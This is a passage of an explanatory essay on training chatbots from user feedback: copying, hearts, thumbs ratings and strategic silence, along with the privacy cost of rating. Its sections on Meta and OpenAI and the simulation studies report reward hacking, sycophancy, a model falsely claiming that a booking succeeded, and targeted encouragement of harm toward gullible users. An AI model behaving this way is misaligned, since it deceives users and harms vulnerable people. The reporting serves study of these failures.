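Developers can also use implicit feedback, which comes from actions people take for their own reasons, such as copying or sharing an answer. It yields much more data than rating buttons, but a missing action is hard to interpret. Someone may copy a useful fact into a document but never copy a reply from a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it. Treating every uncopied reply as bad is therefore the same mistake as treating every reply without a heart as disliked.

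Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM. It assumes that people copy a reply only if they like it and are also inclined to act. Each reply then belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the user liked it and whether they were inclined to act, and only one of the four produces a copy. The method trains one model to estimate the chance q that a user likes a reply and another to estimate the chance t that they are inclined to act. If a reply goes uncopied, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

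q(1 − t) / (1 − qt).

If the user does not copy a reply with q = 0.8 and t = 0.1, there is still a 78 per cent chance that they liked it, so the reward model learns from it mainly as a positive example. Wang and colleagues proved that training this way gives the same result on average as training on everyone's true preferences, if the estimated probabilities are correct.

That condition is hard to meet, because the copying rate gives only the product of q and t. A reply with q = 0.8 and t = 0.1 gets copied 8 per cent of the time, and so does one with q = 0.4 and t = 0.2. In the second case, only 35 per cent of users who didn't copy the reply liked it. To tell the two cases apart, the method needs other information, such as a pattern in how t varies between kinds of reply. Thumbs ratings present the same difficulty, because there are too few counts to determine all the unknowns.

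Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on user actions they simulated from three datasets of explicit ratings. They could therefore check the results against known preferences, but the tests don't show whether the method works on real users' behaviour. The method's starting assumption can also fail, since people sometimes copy an answer to correct it or to show someone how bad it is.

### Reading feedback from ordinary conversation

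Users often react to an answer in their next message, by thanking the model, correcting it or repeating the question. At Google, Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of developers' messages. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8 per cent of turns, more than 13 times the share that had ratings. About 7 per cent of turns were negative and 1 per cent were positive.

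The amount of feedback such a method finds depends heavily on what counts as feedback. WildChat is a collection of conversations from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8 per cent of WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations.

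Feedback in conversation is mostly negative. In *WildFeedback*, 13,582 conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5,447 contained satisfaction, whereas about three-quarters of Claude's thumbs ratings in late 2024 were positive. The products and users differ, but part of the gap is probably because unhappy users have to write again to get a better answer, while happy users can leave.

To find more positive examples, *WildReward* (2026) counts a relevant follow-up question as a sign of approval. It also reclassifies neutral messages as positive when they fall between two positive ones on the same topic, which added about 12,310 examples. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) instead counts a follow-up question that asks for missing information as negative feedback, because the first answer should have included it. The same message could therefore raise an answer's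 score in one dataset and lower it in another.

Automatic detection is also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every user message in a set of conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. Even correctly detected praise can be misleading. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users sometimes praised a model for going along with a harmful request. Training on such feedback gave mixed results.

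Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but that the usual tests miss its value. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time when given the complaint and 70 per cent without it, and the smaller model 53 and 26 per cent. Yet an AI judge often preferred the revision that had not fixed the problem. These percentages also come from an AI judge, whose verdicts on the real complaints agreed only weakly with a human check, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

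Their results also show a limit on using complaints to train a model for everyone. An AI model judged that only 47.9 per cent of the feedback should apply to all users who ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that feedback is useful in their own conversation, but training on it could make the model give vegan recipes to people who didn't want them.

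Reading conversations can't reveal the opinions of people who leave without writing again. About a third of the conversations at Google contained only one message from the user. Even in longer conversations, the user doesn't respond to the last reply, so it may have solved the problem or made the person give up.

With these methods, a user who never rates answers may still give the model feedback by copying an answer or writing that it is wrong, if the company trains on such behaviour.

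## What happened when models were trained on volunteered ratings

Meta and OpenAI have described what happened when they rewarded a model for answers users would rate well. Meta compared versions of a model trained with different weights on users' reactions. OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a model trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew it within days. Simulations and an analysis of Claude users' ratings help explain how an honest rating can make a model worse for other people, or for the person who gave it.

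### Meta's test with heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. They assigned Meta AI users to the versions at random and counted the hearts on replies to at least a million prompts per version.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
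| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals of test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28 per cent rise adds only about 280 per million messages. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher one, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, so a gap of 0.25 between two answers means that annotators would prefer the better one about 56 per cent of the time. The typical loss was therefore modest.

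The model got some of its hearts by saying goodbye more often. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The version with the highest weight began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" and to end conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted.

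Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model also learned to give low scores to some correct refusals. The team tried to filter out examples that rewarded unsafe behaviour, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. Unsafe answers still rose by more than a percentage point.

The weight-0 version is roughly what everyone would have got if no user had given a heart. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so people who came for company may have preferred the versions trained on hearts. Those who wanted help with a task probably got a slightly worse model because of other people's hearts. The heart counts aren't enough to confirm either point, because under every version more than 99.8 per cent of messages got no heart, and a model that says goodbye more often may get more hearts without pleasing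 users more.

A single user who withheld a heart would have changed almost nothing, only adding one more 0 to the roughly 900,000 in the training data. A general decline in hearts might also have had little effect, because the team oversampled replies with hearts to a fixed share of the data. If users had given half as many hearts to every kind of reply, the mix would have stayed almost the same. The model would have changed only if users had given hearts to different replies or Meta had changed the weight.

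### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

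OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The April update included the new reward based on thumbs ratings, changes to the model's memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

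Giving the thumbs reward more weight can change which answer scores higher, even if users' opinions stay the same. Suppose the primary reward puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, while the thumbs reward puts the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the thumbs reward has 20 per cent of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

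#### Why testing missed it

The model did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed prompts and in a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on users. Users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. After the release, OpenAI's staff concluded that they had given too much weight in training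 to exchanges that users liked.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when trial results look good. OpenAI also promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

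#### Whose silence would have helped

If nobody had clicked the thumbs buttons, OpenAI could not have built this reward signal, and people who dislike flattery would probably have got a better model. But OpenAI might still have released a sycophantic model, because HH also scored well on how often users came back.

Silence from users who dislike flattery would have made the model more flattering, because a thumbs-down on a fawning answer pushes training away from flattery. These users stood to gain from other people's silence, not their own. They also benefited from complaining. The most vocal users objected as soon as the update came out, and user feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored before it withdrew the model.

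It is harder to tell whether people who gave flattering answers a thumbs-up were worse off for it. They got more of what they had liked at the time, but some may have preferred sound advice. OpenAI blamed the update's failure on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

#### Other sources of sycophancy

The thumbs reward was not the only cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included the March update that OpenAI restored. OpenAI describes the thumbs reward as new in April, so it probably doesn't explain the March version's behaviour.

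Models can become sycophantic before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four.

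These developers did not use thumbs ratings from a product's users, so the result is weak evidence about how much such ratings changed GPT-4o. But it suggests that a model can flatter people even if none of them rates it, and that much of the flattery would remain if users withheld ratings.

#### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The post doesn't explain what changed in its use of feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a different remedy, in which the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On fixed test prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live trials, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common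 among free users and 75 per cent less among paying users.

Users' preferences still affected GPT-5 through its router, a component that chooses which of several models answers each prompt. OpenAI trained the router partly on how often users preferred its responses. The company also remained under pressure to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. It is unclear from OpenAI's 2026 training summary for GPT-6 Astra whether the company still uses a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

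### When a few users' ratings change how a model treats them

GPT-4o flattered users in general, but a model could also learn to flatter or mislead only the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and used other AI models to simulate users and rate its answers. They then repeatedly trained the Llama model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, the method for unpaired judgements.

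When every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed without the user knowing. Users gave worse ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

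The team then made only a small minority of users exploitable. Users in this setting described a personal problem, such as a temptation to abuse drugs, and their background information hinted at their character. Exploitable users seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave good ratings when it encouraged them to do something harmful. Even when they made up just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could do this even when the background information did not call anyone gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

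Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent exploitable users. The usual remedies were also unreliable. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

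In this simulation, the exploitable users would have gained most from withholding their ratings as a group, because only they rewarded the harmful advice. One of them withholding alone would have gained almost nothing, since the model would have learned the same behaviour from the others in the group. More ratings from the other 98 per cent of users would not have protected them either, because the model could get good ratings from both groups by treating them differently.

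#### When the model can't see what users want

In many products, the model doesn't know which users want flattery. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, also with simulated users. The users talked to the model about personal problems, and its reward depended on how they felt at the end. Some privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The team varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 per cent and tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. The Reddit community had judged half of these posters to be at fault.

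Before training, the model sided with about 34 per cent of the people at fault, telling them that they weren't in the wrong without naming anything they had done badly. Training hardly changed that figure when none of the users wanted validation. The figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who did. The model could still distinguish people at fault from people who weren't about as well as before, but it sided with both more often.

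Among people who were at fault, the model's approval rose almost as much for those who asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points).

When the model could see each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the model in the study by Williams and colleagues. It sided with at least 96 per cent of people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with people at fault who had other goals.

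Training without any validation-seekers is close to an experiment in which that group gives no feedback. In the training environment's default mix, 123 of the 500 simulated users want validation. If the trend is steady, having all of them withhold feedback would make the model side with people at fault about 8 to 11 percentage points less often, while having only one withhold it would change the rate by less than a tenth of a point. Withholding by the whole group would mainly help people who want an honest opinion but can't get one by asking for it. If the model can see what each user wants, though, it would mainly change the answers that the validation-seekers get.

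Both studies used AI models to imitate users, and real people may reward flattery less consistently. Zhang and colleagues also examined models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. When people who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models sided with them more often than the original versions did. These models also differed from the originals in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of users who want validation.

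### Thumbs-up for advice that people later regret

Claude users also tended to favour answers that may not serve them. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could undermine a user's judgement by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, or leading the user to act against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written word for word. Among more than 500,000 rated interactions, all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

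The team also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up was well below average in conversations where users seemed to have left a moral judgement to the AI or acted against their values. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the regret users often expressed in these conversations. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, they found about 50 cases in which people had sent someone, often a partner or relative, messages that Claude had written or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and some said "it wasn't me".

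When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, however, thumbs-up ratings were still more common than average. These users usually don't know that anything has gone wrong, so the developer can't learn about the problem from their ratings.

These data are the ratings people gave, not the results of training on them. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask Claude for moral verdicts or personal messages may also rate more generously than others. The pattern held across all the subjects the team examined, so a simple difference between topics is unlikely to explain it.

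#### What a standard preference model rewards

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) would encourage such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then took increasingly large samples of the answers to each prompt and picked the one the preference model scored highest in each sample. If the preference model favoured answers that undermine users' judgement, these should have become more common among the picked answers as the samples grew.

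Their frequency hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged them. Raw thumbs ratings would suggest a stronger preference for such answers. The AI classifier sometimes labelled nearly identical answers differently, so the test could have missed a small effect.

#### When the rating comes too early

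Suppose someone asks Claude to write a message to their partner, gives it a thumbs-up, sends it and regrets it the next day. The rating was honest, but training on it would encourage more messages like the one they regret. They would have done better to wait before rating it. One such rating would have little effect on the model, but thousands could matter.

People who already regret following an answer are in a different position, because developers can learn something from their thumbs-down that earlier ratings did not show. If they stay silent, developers are left with approval from people who did not yet know the consequences. Developers could collect more of these later ratings by asking users again after some time has passed. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction, and having AI models check in with users periodically.

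### What users know that paid annotators don't

Developers still have reasons to use volunteered ratings, even though some have done harm. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow rules written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. A user knows whether the code ran or the advice suited their situation, while an annotator usually has to guess. Even after its April update failed, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

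Meta's data give this argument some support. Han and colleagues used their reward model to score ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot that had not been trained to attract hearts. The scores predicted the change in hearts during live tests, with a correlation of 0.95. New users whose rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. A similar increase in thumbs-down went with 7 per cent lower odds. These are correlations, and people may return to a chatbot that flatters them, as they did with HH. But the correlations suggest that the reactions reflect something more lasting than a passing mood.

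Relying on annotators alone also has risks. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which preference training taught models to mislead outside evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Annotators are harder to target individually because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer, but it can still learn tricks that work on most annotators.

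Ratings of single answers also train a reward model nearly as well as comparisons do, at least when the raters are annotators. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3 per cent less accurate at predicting people's preferences than one trained on the full pairs.

Developers can use volunteered ratings without giving them much influence. In Meta's test, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts and slightly reduced helpfulness, and the team saw none of the repetitive goodbyes that appeared at 0.3. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. Under that rule, a goodbye would still earn a reward at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a question.

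## Laboratory, survey and policy evidence on why users withhold feedback

Few chatbot users know enough about the training method or other people's ratings to exploit the flaws in DPO or NLHF by staying silent. But some users of services that recommend music or videos hold back ratings to influence what they see next.

### An experiment with a music player

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people rate songs differently when their beliefs about the algorithm change. In the paper's model, a naive listener reacts to each song based only on how much they enjoy it. A strategic listener also considers how the reaction will affect later recommendations, so their likes depend partly on how they think the algorithm uses them.

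The team recruited 750 people online and kept 657 after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. In two five-minute sessions, each person used a music player the team had built and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The team told a randomly chosen half that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population.

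Before the second session, a random third of participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another third read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest read neither message. In fact, the player chose every song in both sessions at random, so better or worse recommendations could not explain any difference in behaviour.

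| What participants believed | Compared with | Difference in songs liked or disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes matter more | No information | +2.9 |
| Listening time matters more | No information | −3.0 |
| They will get personal recommendations | The study is about general tastes | +3.6 |

People who read that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read that listening time mattered. The ratio is 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives it as 1.9.

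The group in the second row came closest to withholding feedback. Its instructions didn't mention likes, yet its members gave three fewer ratings than people who got no information, apparently because they concluded that rating was less worthwhile. This fits the earlier cost model, and they need not have expected a better result from not rating.

The third row suggests that a personal stake makes people rate more. Participants who thought they were helping to measure general tastes gave fewer ratings than those who expected something for themselves. The difference was 4.7 ratings among people who used music services more than once a week and 1.5 among the others. Chatbot users whose ratings train a shared model are in a similar position to the participants who thought they were helping to measure general tastes.

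If participants were steering their recommendations, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Some participants may have just done what the instructions seemed to ask. The researchers argue that this can't explain everything, because people who expected recommendations also made more use of the player's other controls, which the instructions didn't mention. The experiment did not test whether changing one's behaviour led to better recommendations.

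#### What people reported doing elsewhere

After the sessions, the team asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47 per cent described clearly strategic behaviour, 28 per cent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough. The question gave examples, such as not clicking on an advertisement to avoid seeing more like it, which may have prompted some people to agree. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the strategic share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across those sessions.

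Some of the strategic users withheld honest feedback. One sometimes gives no thumbs-up to a song they like "because I don't want my feed filled with similar artists/videos". Others gave false feedback, including a participant who hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. Cen and colleagues did not count how many people used each strategy, so the 47 per cent is not an estimate of how many withhold likes.

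### Why silence pays more in a personal feed

A like can backfire when the user means "I enjoyed this" and the service treats it as "show me more of this". Suppose someone enjoys an occasional cat video, and liking one would raise the share of cat videos in their feed from 5 to 20 per cent. If they would prefer the videos being replaced, they are better off withholding the like. That like would change their feed by 15 percentage points. In the earlier example of a model shared by 10,000 users, one person's rating changed the chance of an answer by about 0.004 percentage points, almost 4,000 times less.

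People who use a personalized feed can also learn from experience. If they stop liking cat videos and the feed improves, they have some evidence that withholding likes helped. If the feed gets worse, they can start liking the videos again. A chatbot user, however, never sees the model that the company would have trained without their rating.

Chatbots that adapt to individual users are closer to a feed. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT's memory affects how it personalises answers and that users control memory separately from training, but it doesn't mention whether a thumbs-up affects memory. Google connects feedback to personalisation more directly. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying questions and answers state that the company saves a user's feedback along with their chats when the Keep Activity setting is on. Google may use this saved activity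 to personalise Gemini, depending on the user's settings and region.

A Gemini user who enjoyed one joke might therefore withhold a thumbs-up to avoid getting jokes in every answer. ChatGPT users with this worry can use a temporary chat, which creates no memories, much as some of the music listeners used private browsing. But this reason for withholding feedback applies only to a chatbot's personalisation, not to the shared model.

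### What chatbot users give as their reasons

In surveys, chatbot users have mostly given practical reasons for withholding feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 78 who had given no feedback through the product, 35 per cent did not know that they could, 27 per cent lacked the time or interest, and 9 per cent were unsure how. Only one person cited doubt that it would help. The survey deliberately sought out people who had given feedback, so it poorly represents the many users who never do, and ChatGPT has changed considerably since 2023.

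More recent interviews also suggest that effort deters feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about how they correct chatbots during a conversation, which takes more work than clicking thumbs up or down. The 11 experienced users often repeated their request, started a new chat or fixed the answer themselves. Several found it hard to explain what was wrong. Four of the five less experienced users had not realised they could give feedback. One experienced user sometimes withheld feedback because they were still learning from the chatbot's answers. This resembles the swing voter's curse, except that the user was deferring to the model instead of to better-informed raters.

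The same team then tested whether making feedback easier would produce more of it. Twenty people each did two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with a similar chatbot called FeedbackGPT, which let them comment on particular passages, reuse common instructions and get help making vague complaints specific. They gave more and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. This is stronger evidence than the interviews that effort keeps people from giving feedback. However, the participants knew they were in a study, and they may have tried the tools partly because they were new.

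Product design can also make rating harder than necessary. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, looked at 40 products with AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. In some of the others, the feedback buttons appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or pressed and held it, and some products accepted feedback on their websites but not in their phone apps. Few explained how users would benefit. A message that feedback "will help improve the model", for instance, describes a benefit to the company.

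The team also interviewed 13 eBay users while they tried out a prototype feedback form. Some doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem. Others saw its value at once. Several thought the company was more likely to use their feedback if the form let them both choose a category and write details.

These interviews also showed that people may see thumbs buttons as the wrong place for a serious complaint. When Frik and colleagues asked participants to imagine a harmful answer, some ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. A developer who trains only on thumbs could therefore miss some of the complaints that matter most to users, even from people willing to make them. Participants also disagreed about whether a thumb applied to one answer or to the whole feature. The study had 13 participants reacting to imagined problems, so it can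 identify obstacles but not how often they stop people from rating.

Evidence that privacy concerns stop people from rating is less direct. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US adults in February 2026 and found that 54 per cent of those who don't use chatbots called concern about their personal information a major reason for not using them. Chatbot users presumably find the risk acceptable, at least for some conversations, and Pew did not ask them about ratings.

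### Complaints about unwanted comparisons

A thumbs button is easy to ignore, but a request to compare two answers can interrupt a user's work. Two users describe their reactions to such requests in posts on OpenAI's community forum. One, in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, objects to testing ChatGPT for free and deletes the chat whenever a comparison appears. The other, Young, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, wants to help improve the product but finds the two answers hard to read side by side on a tablet. When short of time, Young skips the comparison or picks an answer at random. Young was also upset when a comparison appeared during a temporary chat about a parent's illness.

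Two people's complaints don't show how common such reactions are, but they describe two responses that affect training differently. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer answer A, and a quarter of users, with the same preferences as everyone else, don't want to take part. If they skip the question, A still gets 70 per cent of the votes. If they pick at random, A gets only 65 per cent. Users who don't want to read both answers therefore damage the data less by skipping than by guessing, and a developer can protect the data by making skipping easy.

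### What a rating does to a user's data

For a user who has opted out of training, clicking a feedback button once can affect their privacy much more than it affects the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make an exception to this opt-out for feedback. The table covers personal accounts with training on chats turned off, which at Google means turning off Keep Activity.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
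|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may use after a rating | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, including custom styles and preferences | The feedback and context such as the last 24 hours of chats, with any uploads and data from connected apps in them |
| Can it train models on this? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How long it keeps the material | No specific period given for rated chats | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years |
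| Date of the terms | No calendar date | No date | Notice of 29 June 2026, with answers updated on 10 August 2026 |

Another version of OpenAI's training policy, dated 13 March 2026, explains how to opt out but doesn't mention the exception for thumbs ratings.

Google's terms cover the most material beyond the rated answer. If Keep Activity is off and the user gives no feedback, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not use them to improve its AI models. If the user gives feedback, trained staff review it together with the related conversations, and Google keeps the reviewed material separately from the user's account. A person who rates a recipe from Gemini may therefore also share a question they asked about a medical test earlier that day.

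Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. It also leaves out files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied their contents into the chat. But removing an ID doesn't remove a name or a diagnosis that the user typed. Rating also limits what a user can later delete. Anthropic normally erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days but keeps data associated with feedback for five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*, also undated.

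Giving feedback can affect employers too. Anthropic does not train on data from its commercial products by default, but it may do so when someone gives feedback through the thumbs buttons. An employee who rates an answer about an unannounced product could thus let Anthropic train on a conversation that the employer expected to be excluded. OpenAI also excludes business data by default, but API customers can opt in by, for example, giving feedback in its testing tool.

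Users who already allow training on their chats lose little extra privacy by rating an answer, but for those who have opted out, the privacy loss can easily outweigh any benefit from a better model. In the earlier cost example, rating was worthwhile only if a change of answer was worth almost $500 to the user. If that user would also pay 50 cents to keep the conversation out of training, the change would have to be worth more than $12,000.

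This is a good reason to stay silent, but only users who know the terms can act on it. Frik and colleagues found that some phone apps showed no privacy notice with their feedback forms, and others gave different information in their phone and web versions. Some people who have opted out probably rate answers without realising what they share. If users who know the terms stay silent, the ratings will underrepresent both people who care about privacy and conversations about sensitive subjects such as health.

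### Telling strategic silence from ordinary silence

A user who skips a rating saves effort and, if they have opted out of training, also keeps the conversation private. Unlike a gain from the no-show paradox, these benefits are certain regardless of what other users do or how the developer combines ratings. Effort and privacy are therefore more likely explanations for most missing ratings than an attempt to steer training.

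Counting missing ratings can't show why users skipped them, but checking which answers they left unrated might. Someone who finds rating tedious will tend to skip good and bad answers alike, whereas the music listener who feared a flood of similar songs withheld likes specifically from songs they enjoyed. Researchers could look for the same pattern among chatbot users by telling a random half that their ratings personalise their own chatbot and the other half that their ratings train a model for everyone. If people were withholding ratings to steer their own chatbot, the first group would leave more of the answers they liked unrated. Cen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with music, but the chatbot studies relied on surveys, interviews and writing tasks, and none tested whether people withhold ratings to influence training.
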